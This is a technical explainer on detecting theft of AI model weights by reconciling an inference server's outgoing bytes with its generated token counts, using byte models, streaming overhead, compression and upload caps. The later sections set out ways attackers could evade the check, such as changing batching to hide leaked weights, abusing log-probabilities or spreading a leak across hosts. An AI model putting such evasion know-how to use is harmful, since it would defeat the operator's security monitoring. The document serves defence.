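# Reconciling network egress bytes with generated token counts on inference servers

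## Why outgoing bytes are compared with token counts

Comparing a server's network traffic with the text it generates is a way to look for theft of an AI model. AI companies run their models on machines whose main output is text, which takes up far less space than the model itself. If a machine sends out far more data than its text accounts for, the operator needs to find out what the rest is, because an intruder may be copying the model.

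### What an inference server holds and what it sends

An inference server, or host, is a machine that holds a trained model and uses it to answer requests. When a prompt arrives, software splits it into tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. The model then computes how likely each possible token is to come next. The host picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the response is complete. It then sends the response, usually through other machines, to the client, the person or program that made the request. An English token averages about four characters, or four bytes of plain text, so a long answer of 2,000 tokens is roughly 8 kB.

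The numbers used in this computation are the model's weights, which *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research institute RAND, defines as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training sets their values, and afterwards anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the weights need guarding because a thief could run the model on outside machines, without the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

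Developers rarely publish the size of their weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, from the time of Claude 2, described Claude's weights as a terabyte-sized file. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) refers to "multi-terabyte model weights" without giving a figure for any model. Simple arithmetic gives the same order of magnitude, since a trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2 TB. At four bytes per token, 1 TB holds 250 billion tokens of plain text.

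A thief can shrink the file, for instance by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, which cuts 2 TB to 500 GB but somewhat reduces the model's quality. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 Redwood Research blog post, Ryan Greenblatt expected compression to reduce the upload by only some constant factor. An attacker could also use the stolen machines to train a smaller imitation of the model and take that instead. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to do unnoticed, because the training would occupy many processors for a while. Taking only a fragment of the weights would not help much either, because every generated token depends on numbers from all the model's layers. Sending the weights over the network would therefore still mean sending hundreds of billions of bytes or more.

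### The balance between bytes and tokens

The threat here is an attacker who already controls one or more hosts. Anthropic lists many ways to gain that control, including phishing, stolen laptops, tampered software libraries and the abuse of limited access rights. The last step is exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of data out of the protected network. The attacker can read the weights, split them into pieces, encrypt the pieces and send them to a machine outside. Developers often spread a big model over several machines, so the attacker may need to control several hosts or first copy the missing parts across the internal network. Inspecting the content of outgoing traffic does not help much, because encrypted weights and an encrypted answer look alike in transit, but the number of bytes is harder to disguise.

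The check therefore works with two numbers. One is the number of bytes that left the host over some period, its egress. The other is a prediction, which comes from a formula, the byte model, whose inputs are the host's counts of tokens and requests and any other traffic that the operator knows about. The difference is the residual:

**residual = measured bytes − predicted bytes**

A positive residual is a surplus: the host sent more than the byte model can explain.

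Suppose a host reports that it delivered 1 million tokens in an hour, which is about 4 MB of plain text. The switch that connects the host to the network counted 40 MB in the same hour, so the residual is 36 MB, nine times the size of the text.

A gap like this has several ordinary explanations. Many services stream a response as it is generated and wrap every token or two in a separate message with field names and identifiers, so a token can easily take up 40 bytes on the wire instead of four. The host may also have sent some responses twice after a connection failed. It may have sent out logs, or reasoning text that never reached the client and so wasn't included in the count of delivered tokens. A surplus of 36 MB is therefore mostly evidence that the byte model is crude.

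A surplus of 36 MB an hour could still be theft. At that rate, one host would take about 28,000 hours, a little over three years, to send out a terabyte, but a thousand hosts that each leaked a different piece would take about 28 hours. An operator who looks at each machine separately could dismiss every surplus, so operators have to add up residuals across hosts and over time. A residual of zero does not rule out theft either, because an attacker can hide data inside responses that the token count fully explains.

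Comparing outgoing bytes with token counts accounts for most of the ordinary variation in traffic, which makes smaller thefts easier to detect. Monitoring total bytes alone would be simpler, but the alarm threshold would have to allow for the busiest hours. Suppose a host normally sends 40 bytes per token, and delivers 1 million tokens in a quiet hour and 10 million in a busy one. Normal egress then ranges from 40 MB to 400 MB an hour, so the threshold has to be above 400 MB. An attacker who sends 300 MB of weights in a quiet hour raises the total to only 340 MB and doesn't trigger the alarm. The token count for that hour predicts only 40 MB, so the comparison shows a 300 MB surplus.

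### The hard cap and Greenblatt's upload limit

An older and blunter approach is a hard cap, a fixed limit on outgoing bytes that network equipment enforces regardless of what the host reports. It needs no token count. The minimum time needed to steal the weights is their size divided by the permitted rate. A terabyte can leave in 80 seconds through an unrestricted link of 100 gigabits per second, but takes 28 hours under a cap of 10 MB per second and nearly twelve days under a cap of 1 MB per second.

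The cap also has to let the real output through. The proposal by Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is largely about whether it can. Greenblatt suggested limiting the total data that ever leaves the inference servers. The company could then keep serving customers, but an attacker who fully controlled the servers still couldn't get the weights out.

Greenblatt's argument depends on the ratio of a model's size to its lifetime output. He reasoned that if a company's best model handled vastly more tokens in inference than in training, the company would have done better to spend more on training. He therefore expected inference tokens to outnumber training tokens by a factor of ten or a hundred at most, and possibly to be fewer. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between model size and data, imply about 20 training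 tokens per parameter. From this he concluded that the number of inference tokens might be roughly similar to the number of parameters.

That conclusion is at the favourable end of his own range. With 20 training tokens per parameter and a hundred times as many tokens in use, there are 2,000 tokens in use for every parameter. Many of those would be prompt tokens, which the host reads and need not send out. The ratio for egress is therefore lower, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Greenblatt named this ratio as the main uncertainty. He also warned that the scheme would protect weaker, cheaper models less well, since companies use them to generate far more text relative to their size.

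He illustrated the idea with GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. He assumed that GPT-4's compressed weights take up 1 TB and that weights grow tenfold with each generation, which gives 100 TB for GPT-6. For a deliberately huge workload, he assumed the model writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in total. Whether that output is larger than the weights depends on how many bits are sent per token. The last row of the table is his calculation, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to other token sizes.

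| Size of one token | Total output | Compared with 100 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes (plain text) | 3,200 TB | 32 times as large |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | equal |
| 0.1 bit | 10 TB | one tenth |

To get near the last row, Greenblatt proposed keeping a weaker model, whose loss the company could accept, on both sides of the limit. The inner data centre encodes each response using the weaker model's predictions, and the outer one decodes it with its own copy. Predictable tokens then take up almost no data. His colleague Fabien Roger tried a simple version with small language models and got below 1 bit per token, but according to the post, 0.1 bit is unlikely without further measures. The optimistic case therefore depended on future engineering. In the experiment's range, output and weights are closer in size.

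The post also gives an estimate closer to real use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. Greenblatt assumed that a tenth of these came from GPT-4, or about 2 trillion tokens in six months. As plain text, that is 8 TB, eight times his figure for the size of the weights. If outgoing traffic were capped at just enough for this text, an attacker who used the whole allowance could remove the weights in about three weeks.

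It is difficult for an attacker to use the whole egress allowance for stealing weights if the operator also compares outgoing bytes with generated tokens. Customers still expect their answers, so any weights sent on top of those answers add bytes that the token counts don't account for. Greenblatt considered two ways around this, generating large amounts of fake inference traffic and hiding data in genuine responses, and he expected both to be hard to sustain unnoticed at a high rate. He also suggested that the operator regularly shuffle the internal order of the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so that pieces stolen on different days would not readily fit together.

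Greenblatt wanted several separate systems to measure the traffic, fed by physical splitters on the fibre-optic cables, because a host's own traffic counts can't be trusted if an attacker controls it. These systems would count outgoing bytes against a total budget. He did not propose checking each host's bytes against its tokens, although his budget depends on an estimate of the ratio of bytes to tokens.

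He presented all this as tentative. He said he was not a security expert, and he spent about four hours on the post after some 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion. He gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop any theft short of a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that serious work on compression and limits would at least provide a useful line of defence.

### What developers and standards describe

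In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had implemented preliminary egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. They were part of ASL-3, the set of protections that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Most of the more than 100 controls in the set follow ordinary security practice, but Anthropic described the egress controls as more specific to protecting weights.

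The control combines a rate limit, which slows everything down, with security systems that can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use points to possible exfiltration. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. It also reported that setting a limit required its staff to learn what data was leaving its internal systems and why, which improved detection in general. A byte model needs the same inventory of outgoing data. In its description, Anthropic does not explain what counts as unusual, in particular whether the baseline is past traffic, a fixed threshold or the number of tokens served.

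The company's later risk reports add little on this point. In February 2026 Anthropic listed egress controls first among its notable security measures and claimed only that they make the theft of weights slower and easier to detect. It also said its protections were not meant to stop nation-state attackers with novel techniques or insiders with standing access to the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) is a security blogger's second-hand account of the 186-page August report. According to the blogger, egress bandwidth limits are again on a list of ten controls, and the public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Any caveats about the egress control may be among the blacked-out ones. The account does not give the size of the weights.

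The fullest public specification is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against much stronger attackers. It sets out requirements for Security Level 5, a term from the RAND report for defences that could plausibly withstand the most capable state operations. The adversary in version 0.1 (March 2026) is roughly 1,000 experts with years of preparation and a budget of up to $1 billion. A defender facing such an adversary has to assume that some hosts will be compromised.

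The standard puts every system with direct access to the weights inside a Weight Enclave, an isolated network within a single facility. Its control on preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10), requires hardware that limits the bandwidth of everything leaving the enclave. The organisation sets the limit based on the size of the model and the attackers it is defending against, so that copying the weights out would take impractically long. Thiergart and colleagues call this the hard cap, because it limits how much an attacker can take even if every other defence fails or nobody detects the attack.

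The cap works only if the model is substantially larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, a condition that Greenblatt's figures help explain. Where the condition does not hold, the standard requires other controls. To keep the output small, it suggests removing the model's reasoning tokens from responses before they leave the enclave, or sending out aggregated results. The standard covers an enclave that serves an internal network with no outside connections, and it is meant mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research. Applying its provisions to a host that answers millions of outside customers is an extrapolation.

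Besides the cap, SC-7(10) calls for additional mechanisms, including "bandwidth accounting and monitoring", but the draft does not specify what the accounting consists of. The control builds on an older one from NIST, the US standards institute, whose explanatory text mentions analysing traffic for deviations from the expected volume and type. A residual is a deviation from the expected volume, with that volume predicted from the token count. Neither text mentions using tokens for this prediction.

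As of October 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a method for checking outgoing bytes against token counts. Anthropic has disclosed that it limits egress and can block unusual traffic. It may well compare that traffic with token counts internally, but it has not publicly said so. The byte allowance per token and the surplus that should raise an alarm must therefore be derived from engineering reasoning, without a published deployment to test them against.

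## How many bytes one token adds to network traffic

A server wraps a token in several layers of data before sending it, and in a streamed response those layers can be far larger than the text. An operator needs the size of each layer to predict a host's egress. Some sizes come from published measurements and API documentation, and others from the usual header layouts of network protocols. The rest are assumptions until the operator measures real traffic.

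### From a token number to text

A model's vocabulary is a fixed, numbered list of the tokens it can generate. The host picks a token number, and the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and token numbers, looks up the matching text. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) compared seven tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from 50,257 entries for GPT-2 to 262,145 for Google's Gemma 3. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a model family that OpenAI released openly, has 200,019 entries. Identifying one of 200,000 entries takes log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits, or 2.2 bytes, so the token numbers alone for a 500-token answer would fit into about 1,100 bytes.

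Hosts rarely send token numbers in this packed form. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers, has a setting that returns token numbers instead of text. But if the server writes each number in decimal digits, it takes up to six bytes plus a comma, usually more than the text would need.

Servers normally send the generated text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, three for a Hindi letter or a common Chinese character, and four for most emojis. Bytes per token therefore depend on both the script and how many characters the tokenizer fits into a token.

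The rule of thumb of four bytes per token is a little low for English. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 4.64 to 4.84 bytes per token on English web text for five recent tokenizers, with the gpt-oss tokenizer at 4.79. For the same tokenizer on other English text, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) reports 4.97 and *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.55, so the choice of sample text changes the figure by about 9%. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 use the same tokenizer as gpt-oss, so these measurements probably hold for some of OpenAI's closed models too.

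Other kinds of text differ more:

| Text (gpt-oss tokenizer) | Bytes per token | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.55 to 4.97 | Rana and colleagues; *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*; Shravan |
| French | 3.97 | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| Program code | 2.77 to 3.21 | Rana and colleagues; Shravan |
| Hindi | 7.83 | Rana and colleagues |
| Odia | 2.65 | Rana and colleagues |
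| Santali | 1.03 | Rana and colleagues |

Hindi has a high ratio of bytes to tokens because each letter takes three bytes and the tokenizer has single tokens for many common Hindi letter sequences. Santali, a language of eastern India with its own script, also uses three bytes per letter, but the tokenizer splits it into single bytes. Most current tokenizers start from the 256 possible byte values and add longer tokens by merging pairs that occur often in their training text. If a script hardly occurs in that text, its bytes stay unmerged, and a three-byte letter takes three tokens. Shravan gives an Odia sentence of 37 characters, which is roughly 100 bytes. His own tokenizer splits it into 21 tokens of nearly five bytes each, while Mistral's Tekken tokenizer, which has no tokens for the Odia script, splits it into 99 tokens of about one byte each.

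Chinese, Japanese and Korean are closer to English in bytes per token than you would expect from their scripts. *TokAlign++* (2026) reports 3.2 to 4.0 bytes per token for Chinese, 4.3 to 5.8 for Japanese and 3.3 to 3.7 for Korean with the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2 tokenizers. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) reports 6.1 for Arabic, 6.0 for Bengali and 4.5 for Belarusian with the Mistral Nemo tokenizer.

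The ratio of bytes to tokens is less certain for code. Gubler found nearly identical ratios for code among the tokenizers of Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss. But *TokAlign++* reports 4.1 bytes per token of Python for Llama 3 and 3.3 for Gemma, and the two gpt-oss figures in the table differ by 16%. Part of that 16% gap may arise because Rana and colleagues computed their ratios line by line, which could break up tokens that span a line break and the indentation after it.

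Gubler warns against comparing bytes per token across languages, because the ratio reflects both the quality of the tokenizer and the number of bytes UTF-8 needs per character. That is a problem when ranking tokenizers, but an operator estimating egress can use the raw ratio, because only the number of bytes leaving the host matters. However, each ratio applies only to one tokenizer and one mix of text. Gubler measured 1.7 bytes per token for Hindi with GPT-2's tokenizer and 9.3 with Gemma 3's, so replacing the language model can invalidate the old figure.

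Characters per token is a poor substitute for bytes per token. Roberts and colleagues found that the number of characters per token varies almost tenfold, from emojis at the low end to code and essays at the high end. The gap in bytes is much smaller, because most emojis take four bytes and English letters take one. If a trusted machine can read the outgoing text, it can count the UTF-8 bytes directly. The operator needs a ratio only when token counts are all that is available, for example from billing records.

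### The event that carries the text

If the client asks for the whole answer at once, the server sends one message containing all the text. In a streamed response, the server sends a series of messages called events. Each event carries the next piece of text in JSON, a text format that spells out the name of every field.

OpenAI's *Streaming events* documents the fields of such an event. Besides the new text, there are an identifier for the response, the time of its creation, the name of the model and several status fields. The identifier and the time are the same in every event of a response. Written without spaces, with the identifier and model name that OpenAI uses in another example, an event for the word "cable" could look like this:

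```
data: {"id":"chatcmpl-B9MBs8CjcvOU2jLn4n570S5qMJKcT","object":"chat.completion.chunk","created":1741569952,"model":"gpt-6.2-astra","service_tier":"default","system_fingerprint":null,"choices":[{"index":0,"delta":{"content":" cable"},"finish_reason":null}]}
```

The new text, including its leading space, is six bytes long. The rest of the event is the envelope, which is 252 bytes long, including the two line breaks at the end. The response identifier takes up 46 of those bytes. By default, OpenAI also adds a padding field of random characters, which makes the event longer.

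The length of the model's name affects the size of the envelope. In vLLM, if the operator doesn't set a public name for the model, the model field of every response contains the name or file path used to start the server. A 60-character path instead of the 13-character name above adds 47 bytes to each event. At one token per event, that is 47 MB per million tokens, more than the 36 MB surplus in the first example.

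JSON also writes each line break and quotation mark with a backslash, so each takes two bytes instead of one. Code and tool calls contain many of both. JSON also allows a server to write a non-Latin character as a six-byte code, which doubles the size of Hindi text. Whether a server does this depends on its software, and the operator can check by looking at a sample of real responses.

The number of events also depends on the server's settings. vLLM's `--stream-interval` option sets how many tokens the server collects before it sends them, and the default is one. A larger value, such as the documentation's example of ten, makes the text arrive less smoothly but reduces the host's work and may increase its throughput. Speculative decoding can also put several tokens into one event, because a method that uses less compute drafts a few tokens and the main model checks them together. When a character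 consists of several tokens, the server may wait for the last one before it sends readable text.

### The headers around each event

Network software splits outgoing data into packets and adds a header for each protocol. HTTP/2 carries the web response, TLS encrypts it, TCP delivers the data completely and in order, IP addresses the packet to its destination, and Ethernet moves it across the local link. The following sizes are assumptions based on the usual layouts of these protocols, not measurements of an AI company's traffic.

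| Layer | Bytes |
|---|---|
| HTTP/2 frame header | 9 |
| TLS 1.3 header, content type and authentication tag | 22 |
| TCP header with timestamps | 32 |
| IPv4 header | 20 |
| Ethernet header and checksum | 18 |
| **Total** | **101** |

The total varies with the network. IPv6 adds 20 more bytes to each packet than IPv4. If hosts send unencrypted traffic to a gateway inside the data centre, that link doesn't carry the 22 bytes for TLS. Counters also differ in whether they include the Ethernet bytes, so the prediction has to match the point where the bytes are counted.

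A typical packet has room for 1,448 bytes after the TCP header. An event of about 250 bytes fits easily, and a server that sends each event immediately will often use one packet per event. On a busy connection, several events can share a packet and its TCP, IP and Ethernet headers. The byte model therefore counts packets separately from events. It adds all 101 bytes of overhead to every packet, which slightly overstates the traffic from long replies because one HTTP/2 frame or TLS record can span several packets.

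### The byte model and a 500-token answer

Adding up the layers gives the byte model:

**predicted bytes = text bytes + (events × bytes per event envelope) + (requests × fixed bytes per request) + (packets × header bytes)**

The text bytes are either counted directly or estimated by multiplying the number of tokens by the bytes-per-token ratio for the tokenizer and language. The fixed bytes are those that each response sends once, whatever its length. For a streamed response, these are mainly the HTTP response headers, an opening event, a closing event and a short message that marks the end. An unstreamed response replaces the events and end message with a single JSON wrapper, which is about 550 bytes with the fields in OpenAI's example and a complete usage record.

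The first calculation is for a 500-token answer with four bytes of text per token, a 250-byte event envelope and 101 bytes of headers per packet, with each event sent in its own packet. It excludes the HTTP response headers and the opening and closing events, which together would add perhaps one to three bytes per token at this length.

| Delivery | Text | Envelopes or wrapper | Packet headers | Total | Per token |
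|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per event | 2,000 | 125,000 | 50,500 | 177,500 | 355 |
| Ten tokens per event | 2,000 | 12,500 | 5,050 | 19,550 | 39 |
| One unstreamed reply | 2,000 | 550 | 202 | 2,752 | 5.5 |

All three deliveries contain the same 2,000 bytes of text. With one token per event, the envelope and headers add 351 bytes to every four bytes of text. An event holding *k* tokens uses about 4 + 351/*k* bytes per token, which comes to about 74 bytes with five tokens per event and about 11 with fifty. The 40 bytes per token used in the earlier examples corresponds to events of about ten tokens.

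Using measured bytes-per-token ratios and the 252-byte envelope changes the estimates for streamed answers only a little. The next table uses 4.8 bytes per token for English, 3.2 for code and 7.8 for Hindi, and still assumes 101 bytes of headers.

| Answer of 500 tokens | One token per event | Ten tokens per event | One unstreamed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 358 | 40 | 6.5 |
| Code | 356 | 39 | 4.7 |
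| Hindi | 361 | 43 | 9.7 |

When a server streams one token per event, switching from code to Hindi raises the bytes sent per token by little more than 1%, but in an unstreamed reply the same switch doubles them. An operator whose hosts stream token by token therefore needs an exact envelope size but only a rough estimate of text bytes per token. The language mix matters much more for hosts that send whole replies.

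The fixed bytes matter most for short answers. If each request adds 1,000 fixed bytes, sending a million tokens as 2,000 answers of 500 tokens adds 2 MB, while sending them as 100,000 answers of ten tokens adds 100 MB. A service that sorts emails into categories could produce the second pattern. When a client opens a new connection, the host also sends its TLS certificates, which are often several kilobytes. Clients that reuse a connection spread those bytes over many requests.

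### Log-probabilities, usage records and other optional fields

Clients can request optional fields in addition to text, and each belongs in a particular term of the formula. The largest are usually log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to tokens. For each generated token, OpenAI's format can include the token's text, its bytes as a list of decimal numbers, its log-probability and the same details for alternative tokens. The word "the" with its leading space is four bytes of text, but its byte list alone takes 16 characters.

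A log-probability record for one such token takes about 120 bytes without alternatives. Each alternative adds about 64 bytes, so a record with 20 alternatives takes about 1,400 bytes. The total grows with the number of tokens, even when the server puts many tokens into one event, so the formula should include these bytes with the text bytes. For a 500-token answer with 20 alternatives per token, the log-probabilities take about 700 kB, or 350 times the size of the text at four bytes per token.

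By default, vLLM returns at most 20 log-probabilities per token. If an operator removes this limit, a client can request one for every entry in the vocabulary. With 200,000 entries at 64 bytes each, a single token would then carry 12.8 MB, and fewer than 80,000 tokens would account for a terabyte of permitted traffic. According to the documentation, removing the limit may also exhaust the server's memory. The byte model would be nearly useless for that host, since an attacker could pass off a copy of the weights as an ordinary reply. The comparison therefore works only if the maximum is low.

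Usage records are smaller, but they add bytes both once per request and to every event. If a client asks for a usage record, OpenAI ends the stream with an extra event containing the token counts for the whole request. With the usual detail fields, this event is around 450 bytes, which count towards the fixed bytes per request. Every earlier event also gains an empty usage field of 13 bytes. For a 500-token answer sent one token at a time, the empty fields add 6,500 bytes, about fourteen times the size of the record. vLLM has an option that forces usage records for all requests, so one server setting can change every client's traffic.

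Besides text, responses in OpenAI's format can include generated audio and the results of a moderation check. The audio is sent as base64, which uses four characters for every three bytes of sound. It needs its own term, based on its length or its size in bytes, because a ratio derived from text tokens doesn't predict the size of audio. Moderation results arrive once per response, so they belong with the fixed bytes.

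With these additions, an operator can write the formula per million tokens and see how much each change affects traffic. The following figures are for a host that delivers 1 million tokens an hour, one token per event, and sends about 355 MB an hour.

| Change | Effect on hourly egress |
|---|---|
| Answers switch from English to Hindi | +3 MB |
| Every event gains an empty usage field | +13 MB |
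| The network switches from IPv4 to IPv6 | +20 MB |
| The model name grows from 13 to 60 characters | +47 MB |
| Clients request log-probabilities without alternatives | +120 MB |
| Clients request log-probabilities with 20 alternatives | about +1,500 MB |
| The server puts ten tokens into each event | −316 MB |

The 20-alternative row includes a second packet for each event, since the event no longer fits into one.

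### How a batching setting can hide a theft

Several of the ordinary changes above change traffic by more than the leak in the first example, which was 36 MB an hour per host. If an engineer lowers the streaming interval from ten tokens to one and the byte model still assumes ten, every affected host shows a surplus of 316 MB an hour even with no leak.

The opposite change is more dangerous. Suppose the byte model assumes one token per event and predicts 355 MB an hour. An attacker who controls the host raises the interval to ten tokens per event, which reduces the real answers to 39 MB, and fills the remaining 316 MB with model weights. The total matches the prediction, so the residual is zero. On a thousand hosts, this would move a terabyte in a little over three hours. Customers would still receive the correct text, in slightly larger pieces.

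To prevent this, the operator has to count events and packets instead of inferring them from tokens. Like the byte count, the event count has to come from a machine the attacker doesn't control. A gateway that reads the stream could count events as they arrive and raise an alarm when the number of tokens per event changes without a matching configuration change.

The operator can also make the packaging smaller. A host could send its tokens to the gateway in a compact format, and the gateway could build the JSON events for the client. vLLM already offers gRPC, which normally uses a binary format without written-out field names, as an alternative to its usual web interface. Sending fewer, larger messages between host and gateway saves more bytes but makes the user wait longer for each piece of text. A host could reduce that delay by putting new tokens from many simultaneous answers into the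 same packet. If the link then carried about 5.5 bytes per token, as in the unstreamed case, a million tokens would need 5.5 MB. The same 36 MB leak that adds only 10% to the traffic of a host streaming token by token would increase the traffic on this link more than sevenfold.

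## Compression and padding

Compressing or padding a response before sending it weakens the link between bytes and tokens. The compressed size depends on the text's content, because predictable text shrinks more than surprising text. Padding adds bytes that don't correspond to any token.

### gzip on whole replies and on streams

Many web servers compress responses with gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short reference to its earlier occurrence and gives frequent characters shorter codes. Each client states in its request whether it accepts compressed responses, so a server may send different numbers of bytes to two clients that receive the same tokens.

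The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so lower is better. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, give about 0.33 as gzip's usual ratio on text. On real chatbot conversations they measured an average of 0.44, with topics ranging from 0.39 for science and mathematics to 0.49 for general chat. (Their main table lists gzip at 0.77, because there they divide by the size of packed token numbers, which take up less space than text.)

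These figures are for complete texts. A streaming server has to send each event before the answer is complete, so it flushes gzip's buffered data after every event, which adds about five bytes each time. However, gzip keeps the last 32 kB of the stream in memory, and the envelope hardly changes between events, so two short references can replace nearly all of it. Based on the format's rules, an event with 250 bytes of envelope and four bytes of text should shrink to about 16 bytes. The next table applies this estimate and the measured ratio of 0.44 to the earlier 500-token answer, including packet headers.

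| Delivery | Uncompressed | With gzip | Per token with gzip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per event | 177,500 bytes | about 58,500 bytes | 117 bytes |
| One unstreamed reply | 2,752 bytes | about 1,220 bytes | 2.4 bytes |

When a reply is streamed, gzip shrinks the formatting around the text but barely shrinks the text itself, because a single new word is too short to compress. It can't compress the packet headers, which the network software adds afterwards, and these make up 101 of the 117 bytes that remain after compression. When a reply isn't streamed, most of the saving comes from the text, so the saving depends more on the topic and language.

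### Arithmetic coding with a language model

A language model can compress text much further than gzip, which is why Greenblatt proposed keeping a copy on each side of the upload limit. Arithmetic coding uses the model's next-token probabilities to encode the text as bits. The sender starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and narrows it for each token, keeping a share of the range equal to the token's probability. It then sends a binary number inside the final range. The receiver runs the same model, reconstructs the same ranges and reads off the tokens.

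A likely token barely narrows the range, so it needs few bits. A token with probability *p* costs −log₂(*p*) bits. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Waiting to Decompress*, illustrate this with the words "the quick brown", after which a model might give "fox" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.1 and "cat" 0.05. "Fox" then costs half a bit and "cat" 4.3 bits. Suppose the text goes on with "jumps" and "over", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9:

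| Token | Probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.7 | 0.515 |
| jumps | 0.8 | 0.322 |
| over | 0.9 | 0.152 |
| **All three** | **0.504** | **0.989** |

The three tokens together take about one bit, whereas three packed token numbers from a vocabulary of 200,000 would take 53 bits. If the last word were "sideways", with a probability of 0.01, that word alone would need 6.6 bits. The total would rise to 7.5 bits, more than seven times as many for the same number of tokens.

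Rinberg and colleagues tested this method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sorted the conversations into 50 topic clusters and chose ten. For each, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model in one kind of text. They then used Mistral-7B, a small, openly available model, to compress conversations of at least 200 tokens that they had kept out of the training.

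| Topic | Base model | With matching adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay and fiction | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Translation and language | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| General chat | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Code and technical | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| **Average of all ten topics** | **0.18** | **0.09** |

Even an adapter trained on the wrong topic brought the average ratio down to 0.13. In practice, the software has to choose an adapter for each response. A program given only the prompt picked the right one 55% of the time, and the ratio was still 0.10. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, matching adapters reduced the average from 0.17 to 0.10.

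These ratios are relative to the size of a packed token number, which is about 15 bits for Mistral's vocabulary. A ratio of 0.18 is therefore about 2.7 bits per token, and 0.09 is about 1.4 bits. Plain text at four bytes per token takes 32 bits, so the adapted model's 1.4 bits is roughly 4% of the original size. In Greenblatt's GPT-6 scenario, total output equals the 100 TB of weights at one bit per token, so at 1.4 bits it would be about 140 TB.

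The paper also describes lossy methods, which deliver a different text from the one the large model first wrote. In one, the model rewrites its answer as briefly as possible, which roughly halved the compressed size on competition mathematics. Only the rewrite crosses the network, so a count of all generated tokens would predict too many bytes.

The more extreme method is a version of Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer, asks the large model ten yes/no questions about it, then revises the draft. The large model's side can work out the questions by running an identical copy of the small model, so only the ten answers have to cross the boundary. They take ten bits whether the final text has 200 tokens or 1,000. For such a host, the byte model would have no term for tokens, only a fixed number of bytes per request, nearly all of them packet headers. According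 to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post about the paper, the method isn't ready for production because it improves only some of the small model's answers.

### Speed and reproducibility

Compressing with a language model requires running a second model on every response. Kipf and colleagues compressed 57.5 KiB per second with a small model on a GPU that rents for $0.80 an hour. At four bytes per token, compressing a million tokens would take a little over a minute and cost about 1.5 cents, and decompressing them would cost about the same. They conclude that the method is far too expensive for archives, because the savings on storage fees would take ten years to cover the computation. An operator protecting weights worth far more than disk space could easily find the cost acceptable. Fabrice Bellard's *ts_zip*, a compressor built on an even smaller model, processes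 up to 1 MB per second on a consumer GPU.

Both machines must also compute exactly the same probabilities, which is a harder problem. Kipf and colleagues note that changing the batch size, the number of texts a processor handles at once, changes the order of its calculations and can slightly alter the results. In arithmetic coding, one such difference can garble the rest of the message. Rinberg and colleagues limit the damage by restarting the code at regular intervals, but they describe compression across different machines as an open problem. UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025) describes a compressor that instead stores each token's rank in the model's list of likely next tokens. It also needed special software to make the model's calculations reproducible.

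Failed decoding also adds bytes. A 500-token answer takes about 86 bytes at 1.4 bits per token and 2,000 bytes as plain text. If one answer in a hundred fails to decode and the host resends it uncompressed, the average rises by 20 bytes, or 23%. The byte model must therefore count these fallbacks separately.

### Effects on the residual

Compression, like larger events, makes a leak of fixed size stand out more. The following figures are for the earlier leak of 36 MB an hour from a host that delivers 1 million tokens an hour in 500-token answers. The last row assumes that each answer travels to a gateway in its own packet, without JSON.

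| How the host sends its answers | Normal hourly egress | Leak relative to normal egress |
|---|---|---|
| One token per event | 355 MB | 0.1 times |
| One token per event, gzip | 117 MB | 0.3 times |
| Whole replies | 5.5 MB | 6.5 times |
| Whole replies, gzip | 2.4 MB | 15 times |
| Whole replies, adapted language model | 0.4 MB | nearly 100 times |

Smaller output also allows a lower hard cap on egress. The post about the paper assumes that a company sends out roughly 1 TB of text a day, counting two bytes per token, and that its model is also 1 TB. With a cap just large enough for the text, an attacker could take the model in one day. If the text is compressed with the base model and the cap is lowered to match, this would take about five days, or about ten with the adapters. A company that currently sends plain text would start from about twice as many bytes, so it would gain correspondingly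 more from compression.

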